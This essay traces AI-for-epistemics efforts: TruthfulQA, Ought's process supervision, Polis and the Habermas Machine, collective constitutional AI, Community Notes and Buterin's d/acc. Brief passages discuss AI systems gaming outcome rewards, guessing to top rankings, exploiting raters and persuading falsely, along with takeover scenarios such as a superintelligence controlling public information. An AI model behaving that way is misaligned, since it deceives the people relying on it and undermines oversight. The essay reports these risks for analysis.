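Larger versions of WebGPT also gave more answers that were both truthful and informative, the opposite of the pattern in the original test. But the raters judged whether the quoted sources supported an answer, and a system can satisfy them by quoting the most convincing page instead of the most reliable one.

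Ought, a nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, took a different approach with Elicit, a research assistant. Elicit began as a forecasting tool in 2020, and by 2021 it was using language models to find academic papers and extract their main findings. In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained the thinking behind it in "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought wanted to build systems out of reasoning steps that people could understand and check one at a time, whereas developers usually train a system by rewarding good final results.

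If asked whether a drug prevents strokes, for example, a system trained on outcomes would give an answer and learn from whether it was right. In a system built on Ought's principle, one step would find the trials, another would record how many patients each had, another would check whether doctors assigned treatment at random, and a last one would combine the results. A doctor could inspect each step and find the one that went wrong. Checking the steps would be especially useful for long-range forecasts and policy choices, where the outcome may not be known for decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought this approach was safer, because a powerful system rewarded only for results might find harmful ways to produce them, or learn to make the results look good.

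Companies will prefer to train AI systems on results rather than on reasoning steps if doing so produces better answers. People also may not be able to follow every step of an advanced system's reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that an industry dependent on outcome-trained systems would find it hard to switch. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. That year, OpenAI researchers found that rewarding each step of a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding the final answer. The first method solved 78% of test problems and the second 72%. But in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 reasoning model mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

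### What later models changed

Developers soon found that they could train away many of the errors TruthfulQA measured. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on the test before training with human feedback, but much better afterwards. This supported the benchmark's original conclusion that making models larger would not be enough on its own to make them truthful. The test also became less useful, because developers could now easily target popular misconceptions. Its questions and answers had been online since 2021, so newer models had probably been trained on them.

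The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which many developers used because it was easy to score, had a worse flaw. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about the wording of the options were enough to pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without using the question. A high score on that version may therefore show little more than familiarity with the test. The benchmark's creators released a corrected version the same month.

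Researchers turned to harder factual questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in October 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer. The company's best model at the time got 43% right without searching the web. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on a cleaned-up version of the test. Web search, the new feature in WebGPT, is now a normal part of chatbots.

The distinction between being knowledgeable and being truthful has become more useful than the original test. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers compared two small models on SimpleQA. One answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. Ranking them by correct answers alone would put the first model ahead, though it made almost three times as many errors. The researchers argued that models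 learn to guess from such rankings. Under the standard proposed in 2021, the second model would be far more truthful, and it would give someone checking a medicine much less false information. Several of the same researchers later came to doubt that truthful answers are enough to help people reason well.

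## Digital democracy and collective intelligence meet AI safety, 2012–2026

Evans and his colleagues never settled who should judge what AI systems say. Since 2012, programmers and activists in civic technology (software for government and public life) had been working on the related problem of how a large public can reach a decision together. Few of them started out with any interest in AI risk.

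In Taiwan the movement grew out of g0v, a network of volunteers who built better versions of government websites at the same addresses, with "gov" changed to "g0v". In 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China, and g0v members streamed the debates online. Audrey Tang, a programmer who supported the protest, recalled in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that by the end, around 20 civil society organisations had agreed on a coherent set of demands. Later that year the government hired Tang to advise the cabinet.

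The volunteers then launched vTaiwan, a process for drafting rules with the public. It began with an online conversation, followed by a broadcast meeting with officials and scholars and a smaller meeting of the people most affected. The government would act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet do so. The first topic was company law. The next well-known topic was Uber, whose UberX service let people without taxi licences carry passengers.

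For the online stage, vTaiwan used Polis, a program that Colin Megill, Christopher Small and a third founder had begun developing in Seattle in 2012. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks in the summer of 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, and the points they agreed on helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August. Polis first sorted the participants into four groups, which soon merged into two. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, drawing on Tang's account, reports that one side wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, while the other often preferred Uber to an ordinary taxi.

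The government later allowed taxis booked through an app to be any colour, but reserved street pick-ups for yellow cabs. Enforcement was a separate problem. Officials tried to cancel Uber's permission to invest in Taiwan, but Tang doubted this would be enough, because the app could keep running without a local company.

### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in Polis vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and can add statements for others to vote on. They can't reply to one another, which removes most of the opportunity for a quarrel. Suppose eight people vote on four statements about a ride-hailing app, with + for agree and − for disagree:

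| Statement | Voters 1–5 | Voters 6–8 | All who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a car may carry paying passengers | + + + + + | − − − | 63% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| The city should ban the app | − − − − − | + + + | 38% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Passengers should be able to rate taxi drivers | + + + + + | + − − | 75% | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 |
| Every driver must insure passengers | + + + + − | + + + | 88% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

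Polis records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, so each person's votes form a row of numbers. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place voters on a two-dimensional map. Another, k-means clustering, groups voters who are close together. Voters 1 and 5 differ only on insurance, while voters 1 and 7 differ on three of the four statements, so the software puts voters 1 to 5 in one group and the rest in another, without any information about who drives a taxi.

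The last column is a measure called *group-aware consensus*. For a statement *s*, it multiplies together the share of each opinion group *g* that agrees:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

A simple majority would pass the first statement by five votes to three, but its group-aware score is zero because everyone in the smaller group opposes it. The insurance rule scores highest. To avoid reading too much into a few votes, Polis adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary non-agreement to each group's count. This lowers the insurance score to 0.57 and raises the ratings score slightly, to 0.34, without changing the order.

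The result depends on how the software draws the groups. A minority can block a statement if it forms its own cluster, but not if its members are scattered across the clusters. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber consultation, points out that publishing the code doesn't make this easy to check, because the algorithm and the incoming votes keep affecting each other. The site's design and its users' behaviour also shape the outcome, and their effects are hard to separate from the algorithm's.

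### What language models added

Polis could count a million votes, but people still had to remove duplicate and abusive statements, sort the rest by topic and write a report. In June 2023, Small, Vendrov and colleagues tried Anthropic's Claude on these tasks in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*. They thought its summaries made entirely new methods possible, though the limit on how much text it could take in at once noticeably reduced the quality of the results.

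In March 2023, a forum began meeting every two weeks for seven months. Its participants included Megill, the DeepMind researcher Michiel Bakker and two OpenAI employees, Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). Earlier tools reached large numbers of people by limiting what each person could do, usually to voting. The paper argues that a language model can hold open conversations with many people at once, so organisers might no longer have to choose between a rich discussion and a large one.

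Bakker and others at DeepMind built the best-known test of that idea, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system is designed to write a statement that a whole group will endorse. Five people each spend five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated ranked-choice election, with a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The real participants then rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

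*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator, trained them for the task and offered them a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional.

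People's views also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous went from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people read one another's opinions without mediation. It rose by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won, so consulting people separately may matter more than using AI.

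Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. Participants' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of Britain, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts.

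The machine can't check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, raises another objection, that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic participation. People in the experiments never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues agree that participants may have missed the benefits of meeting in person.

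### AI companies consult the public

The connection with AI safety became explicit in February 2023, when Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project. Its founding paper, the *CIP Whitepaper*, describes a "transformative technology trilemma", in which societies give up one of safety, public participation or progress to get the other two. Unrestrained markets sacrifice safety, technocrats sacrifice participation, and a society that avoids both may stagnate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the founders invited effective altruists to work with them and expected "productive worldview disagreements". They presented the trilemma as a companion to Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, and wanted better ways for the public to decide which technologies should come first.

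The project's *alignment assemblies* asked ordinary people how AI should behave. Its partners included OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's digital ministry, which Tang then led. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to choose rules for AI, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

OpenAI summarised the results, which were mixed, in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team used a method for finding agreement across divided groups, and every guideline it produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant answering certain questions, and they strongly disagreed with the outcome. Many teams found that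 opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online also tended to be more optimistic about AI. The result of a single public consultation may therefore depend on when it was held and how participants were recruited.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Anthropic already used *Constitutional AI*, in which a model judges pairs of answers against written principles and training rewards the better one, but the company's staff had chosen the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 to propose and vote on principles in Polis. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions left 275 statements.

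The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement could pass if about 85% of each agreed (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, calls this a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority that forms its own group, but not the 15% who dissent within each group.

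About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI easy to use for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are confident that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

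Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. They dropped the proposal that AI should report illegal activity because chatbots at the time had no way to do so.

Both companies kept some of this work. Drawing on the experiment, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For the new constitution it released in January 2026, it took advice from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that they largely agreed with the rules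 and that the company had changed some where they did not. Each company still decided which public views to adopt.

### From Kentucky to civic AI

Local governments could use the same tools without an AI company's permission. In 2018, over 2,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, joined a Polis conversation and cast nearly 250,000 votes. Warren County, which includes the city, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, it held a larger Polis conversation with Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and measured how much people agreed on each. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* says Sensemaker did in minutes what would have taken a team days or weeks.

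The county's head, Doug Gorman, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting would draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Online, he found wide agreement, including over 80% support for redeveloping the riverfront. Volunteer groups used the results to write recommendations, and in April 2026 the county government received the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which has nine priorities, including one that covers the riverfront. The volunteers had already been meeting for months, so it is hard to tell how much difference the votes made. Residents also chose whether to take part. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, addressed that weakness in a national version, "We the People", by recruiting about 2,500 Americans across all congressional districts.

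Tang had meanwhile turned the Taiwanese experience into a general programme. In 2024 Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, with many volunteer contributors, published *Plurality*, a book about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. Tang then worked on "civic AI" with Caroline Green at Oxford. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sets out six principles based on the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with relationships and dependence. Civic AI would mean many small AI systems, each serving and answerable to one community, instead of a single system meant to reflect everyone's values. Tang and Green say it would complement technical safety work.

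The main example is Taiwan's response to fake advertisements. In March 2024 Tang saw an AI-generated video on Facebook of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering investment advice. The government sent 200,000 random text messages, and 447 people who matched the population in age, education, region and occupation discussed the problem in groups of ten. Parliament passed new laws within months, and Tang (2025) writes in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* that the scam ads were gone by 2025. Elsewhere, Tang reports that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The laws probably caused most of the decline, since they made platforms responsible for checking advertisers. The assembly made a strict law acceptable in a country wary of regulating speech.

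### When the public agrees on something false

People in this movement mainly want decisions to be legitimate, meaning that those who have to live with a rule have had a fair say in it, whereas the longtermists who developed AI for epistemics mainly want decisions to rest on accurate beliefs so that governments avoid catastrophe. The two aims often go together, but a statement can be wrong even if every opinion group supports it.

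The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's accuracy depends on how accurate each voter is. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and judge it independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. Discussion can raise each person's chance of being right, but it also makes their errors less independent. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people's views on policy questions converged. Most of those questions had no agreed right answer, so the results can't show whether people converged on the truth.

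The distinction matters most for technical questions about AI. An assembly can decide how much risk a country should accept for the sake of cheaper medicine, but it can't find out by voting whether a model is hiding its aims. Training on agreement has a similar problem. Tang wants community assistants to learn from "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", which rewards answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. X's Community Notes works on a related principle, showing a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A system trained on such agreement could learn to give answers that offend nobody, much as Wei Dai feared that one trained on ratings of philosophy would exploit its raters' blind spots.

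Tang replies that alignment involves choosing between values, such as free expression and protection from fraud, and that a few researchers have no special authority to choose for everyone. Tessler and colleagues say their machine should be one part of a larger process with a balanced group of participants, and note that assemblies can hear experts without letting them decide the outcome. The public's choices also give some reassurance, since the Americans in the Anthropic experiment asked for objectivity and got a model that was more willing to defend the moon landing as real. One reader of Tang's essay wanted more than deliberation and cited the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which made binding rulings after open argument and treated a unanimous verdict as suspect.

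Longtermists have their own reasons to care about legitimacy. The US intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts but barely used them, and a government that distrusts its advisers may ignore a correct warning about AI. Many longtermists also fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, and a habit of public decision-making would make that harder. But people not yet born can't vote in Polis, so someone has to speak for them, and a representative sample of today's adults may not do so.

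Tang has also looked for common ground among people worried about AI itself. In another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang talked with the technology critic Tristan Harris and compared people who want a "race to safety" with those who want to "shut it all down". The two groups' forecasts for five or ten years ahead differ, but Tang thought they agreed on what to do in the short term.

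## Information defense in defensive accelerationism, 2023–2026

In autumn 2023, people in the technology industry were arguing about whether AI was moving too fast or too slowly. That October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for markets to drive technology forward and listed the precautionary principle as an enemy. It appealed to followers of *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a loose online movement that wanted to speed up technology, especially AI. On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said little about why. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week.

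Ten days after the firing, Buterin (2023) published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay on where technology should go. Fortune (2023) presented it as a reply to Andreessen, and the cryptocurrency news site Unchained as a response to the OpenAI dispute. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that two world wars look like brief dips on the chart. But he thought people had to choose which technologies to speed up, because pursuing profit would not by itself lead to the right ones.

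Buterin feared that AI might kill everyone, and the following year he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8% or 9%. He also feared that AI would let a tiny group watch and control a whole country permanently. He objected to safety plans that rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and OpenAI's board had just shown him how badly such a group could perform. In nine polls of his followers, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single company, government or international body have it first. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the researcher Michael Nielsen pointed out that a cryptocurrency founder's followers were always likely to dislike central control.

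### Defence and freedom

Buterin's programme, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential (as in differential progress). He thought the balance between attack and defence shaped politics as well as safety. Mountains helped Switzerland stay free by letting small communities protect themselves. On the open steppes of Central Asia, armies could arrive from any direction, so people needed a powerful ruler to protect them and could not easily remove a bad one. Buterin wanted technology to give everyone the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

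He divided defensive technology into four fields. *Macro-physical defense* covers large objects, and his main example was infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, since he expected broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. *Bio defense* includes vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics. He separated *cyber defense* from *info defense* by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Protecting a bank account is cyber defense because everyone agrees that a hacker who breaks in is in the wrong. Info defense includes tools for situations such as two politicians accusing each other of lying about vaccines, where their supporters will disagree about who needs stopping.

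Scams are harder to identify than break-ins but easier to identify than political lies. Buterin wanted browsers and cryptocurrency wallets to warn users about them automatically.

One person can buy a better lock, but nobody can check every claim alone, so info defense has to draw on the judgment of many people. Governments often give that job to an official body. In his 2025 sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin blamed "centralized epistemology" for the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. He also hoped that good tools would make people less eager for censorship, much as better locks reduce the need for police.

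Nielsen doubted that anyone could sort technologies neatly into defensive and offensive. A vaccine protects people, but a government could kill its enemies by withholding one. Information is even harder to classify, since people who spread false stories often believe they are helping, and "today's misinformation can be tomorrow's conventional wisdom." Buterin accepted that some cases would be ambiguous, and that "defence" was a strained description of tools such as Polis, which help well-meaning people find agreement.

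### How Community Notes works

Buterin's favourite example of info defense was Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X add short corrections to other people's posts, usually with a link to a source. Twitter began testing it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and extended it to users worldwide in December 2022. Other volunteers rate each note, and the public can see it only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In a conference talk, *Community Notes* (2024), Jay Baxter, who helped build the system, described its aim as neutrality that people can verify for themselves.

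The software records each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings using this formula:

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, *μ*, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater effect, *i*ᵤ, is high for people who like most notes. The note effect, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after the software has accounted for the other terms. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, matches the note's, *f*ₙ. It is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. X generally shows a note once *i*ₙ reaches 0.40.

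Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.3, and for simplicity all rater effects are zero.

| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Average from all 100 | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Broadly liked | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

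For the one-sided note, the numbers have to satisfy 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.2. A simple average would rank this note first. Under the formula, the note is popular largely because 80 of the raters were on its side, so adding another thousand supporters from that side would not help it. The real software also penalises large values, and it penalises the rater and note effects more heavily than the viewpoints, so a note gets little credit for ratings that viewpoint can explain.

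Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their ratings, without any data on who is left-wing or right-wing. Yet when Buterin examined the results in a blog post in August 2023, the scale closely resembled the left-right divide in American politics. According to Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes*, Elon Musk promoted the post, in which Buterin compared the system to cryptocurrency projects that work without a central authority. Anyone can download the code and ratings and rerun the calculation. Buterin also defended the system's caution, as he thought it better to leave ten misleading posts unmarked than to attach an unfair note to one. As with Polis, though, agreement between opposing groups is only indirect evidence of truth.

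### What the notes achieve

The notes that appear are usually accurate, at least on subjects researchers have checked. Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that 97.5% of 205 sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely correct. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a public note cut a post's later reposts by about 46% and likes by about 44%. They followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and compared those that received a public note with similar posts that did not.

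Over a post's whole life, however, a note reduced reposts by less than 12%. If a note nearly halves the reposts that come after it, a reduction this small implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when it appeared. In 2024, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues similarly found no clear evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. They suggested that notes appear too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

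Many notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued, studied 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X showed the public no note on 74% of them. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of 1.7 million notes on all subjects had never gone public. Some were surely bad, but a rule that requires opponents to agree will be slowest on the most divisive claims, where a correction may matter most.

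AI can speed up note writing. In July 2025, X began letting developers connect AI systems that draft notes. People still do all the rating, and AI-written notes must pass the same test as other notes. Researchers including Baxter and Michiel Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, had supported this division of labour but warned that AI could overwhelm raters with notes or learn to write ones that were persuasive and wrong.

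Haiwen Li and Bakker then tested an AI writer on X for three months. The AI searched the web, examined images and video, and wrote 1,614 notes, which were compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. More than 42,000 raters took part, and on average they found the AI's notes more helpful, including across different political views. This is more convincing than a laboratory result would be because the raters were ordinary volunteers rating notes on real posts. But the ratings measure what raters found helpful, and a fluent note with a respectable link could be rated highly even if it misread its source.

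### Info finance

Buterin's second example was prediction markets. During the OpenAI dispute, a market on Altman's future had helped him understand what each hour's news meant. In November 2024, after traders had bet heavily on the US presidential election, he named the wider idea *info finance*. *Info Finance* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his method of starting from a fact one wants to know and designing a market to reveal it.

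A *decision market* shows how this could help a government. Suppose a city will build either bus lanes or a tram, and wants to know which would leave more residents satisfied in two years. It opens three markets. The first pays $1 if the city chooses bus lanes, and trades at $0.60. The second pays one cent for each percentage point of satisfaction if the city chooses bus lanes, and nothing otherwise. The third does the same for the tram. If the second trades at 42 cents and the third at 32 cents, traders expect

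- 42 / 0.60 = 70% satisfaction with bus lanes
- 32 / 0.40 = 80% satisfaction with a tram.

The market therefore favours the tram, although traders think the city will probably choose bus lanes. This inference could still be wrong if the city would build a tram only when its finances were strong, because residents might then be happier whatever it built.

Prediction markets have rarely worked on minor questions, because no skilled trader will spend a day on research to earn a few dollars. Buterin expected AI to change this. An AI trader costs so little to run that a market might give useful answers with only $10 of trading. He imagined millions of tiny markets on questions too minor to justify a human expert's time.

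Small markets are also the easiest to manipulate. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site that the FTX Future Fund had supported, and reported in 2025 that the effects on prices were still visible 60 days later. The effects faded somewhat, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. AI traders might correct a false price quickly, but someone who wanted to mislead the public could also use AI to push thousands of prices at once. In 2023 Buterin acknowledged that prediction markets are often flawed but argued that confident social media personalities are often worse. This is a fair defence of using markets as one source among several, but it is less help to an official who must act on a single price.

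Even accurate prediction markets are useful only if people outside them pay attention. The magazine Asterisk asked whether anyone besides bettors wants the forecasts, a problem the US intelligence agencies' market had also faced. Buterin came to share part of this worry, writing on X in February 2026 that prediction markets were increasingly focused on sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which give society very little information.

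Buterin applied the same thinking to grants in *deep funding*. Most people are bad at judging large quantities. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Buterin would therefore ask jurors a narrower question, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models would answer thousands of similar questions that the jurors had no time to consider, and the system would give most weight to the models that best matched the jurors' answers on a small sample.

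### If there is only one chance

The most serious objection concerned speed. Buterin's 2023 essay had pointed out that societies often fix the problems their technology causes, as they did with smog and the ozone layer. Readers on LessWrong replied that people had years to notice those problems, but would have no time to invent a defence if a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity soon after it was built.

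Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the most compelling criticism he had received was that, if strong AI was only a few years away, speeding up good technologies would not be enough and people would also have to slow down dangerous ones. He favoured making AI users, and in some cases the companies behind the systems, legally liable for harm. He also considered liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would give everyone a reason to improve security. If liability was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. One approval would cover all the chips, so no government could exempt its own army.

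He thought these measures would only buy time, because whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wanted to use that time to build defenses against the ways an AI might take over. Cyber defense would protect against an AI that hacks computers, bio defense against one that releases a plague, and info defense against one that persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. He gave Taiwan's liability rules for false advertising as an example of a law that encourages info defense.

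In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin also argued that defence need not win everywhere, since strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubted that war as a whole now favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Some listeners found this unconvincing, because secure computers don't protect anyone from a biological virus. Buterin himself said his approach would fail if AI progress feeds on itself, because a small lead would keep growing and a single breakthrough might let the leader overtake everyone before the others could respond.

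Nielsen worried about a more distant possibility, which he called *recipes for ruin*. These are weapons that could end civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. He thought the only sensible policy against them would be to avoid discovering the recipe. He also asked who would pay for defence, since the makers of COVID-19 vaccines kept only a tiny share of the value they created. Buterin's later work on funding partly answered this question.

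### Whether persuasion favours the attacker

Wei Dai welcomed the essay but repeated his older argument that it is easier to train AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. He also expected AI to favour large organisations, which would undermine the programme's goal of decentralisation.

Buterin replied most fully in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant home testing by 3 and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together that would be a factor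 of 18, roughly enough to stop measles. But these physical defences depend on info defense because, he added, nobody would want to build them if the AI controlled public information thoroughly enough.

Buterin proposed two ways to resist an extremely persuasive AI. The first was a more fragmented internet, so that no one could reach everybody through a single channel, though corrections would also have trouble reaching everybody. The second was a personal AI that runs on the user's device, works only for that user, and helps them analyse the persuader's messages while being only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He cited Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

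An app can check a link against a list of known scams, but a skilled persuader might mislead people without saying anything false. The tool would then have to judge whether an argument was misleading, and Wei Dai thought nobody knew how to train an AI to do that. Buterin admitted that it would be very hard to get everyone using such tools within a few years. He suggested starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies, because they would make the most important decisions and many already consulted several AI systems.

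Kokotajlo posted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where it drew more than 50 comments. Critics of Buterin's argument pointed out that the best AI systems in the AI 2027 scenario are all on the same side, so they could supply a bad analyser if people asked them to design an honest one. Buterin's answer depends on independent systems staying close behind the leader, which is why he thought hostility to open models, whose files anyone can download, had become more dangerous.

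### The dispute of 2026

Buterin's writing in 2026 shifted towards how people use AI and who controls it. In February, he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, 2026). In his view, systems that run for long periods without human correction produce worse work now and will be dangerous when they are more capable. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), by Buterin, Dew and Pande, discussed the risk of relying too much on AI and "sanctuary technology", which protects people without limiting their freedom.

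On 28 November, Buterin publicly disagreed with Alexander, who had defended a fallback called Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety race ahead, then use their lead to make their AI safe before rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argued, with only "medium confidence", that this was practically the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate the technology, since both assume that the right people will win and then behave well. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarised his alternative as stronger defences for everyone, wider access to open models, and splitting the files of powerful models between several holders.

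Alexander replied that Plan C was never his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he most favors a pause that includes governments and, failing that, one agreed among the companies most concerned with safety. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree. Each would then have to judge whether its rivals were hiding progress, with every reason to assume the worst.

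## The proposal gets its name, 2024

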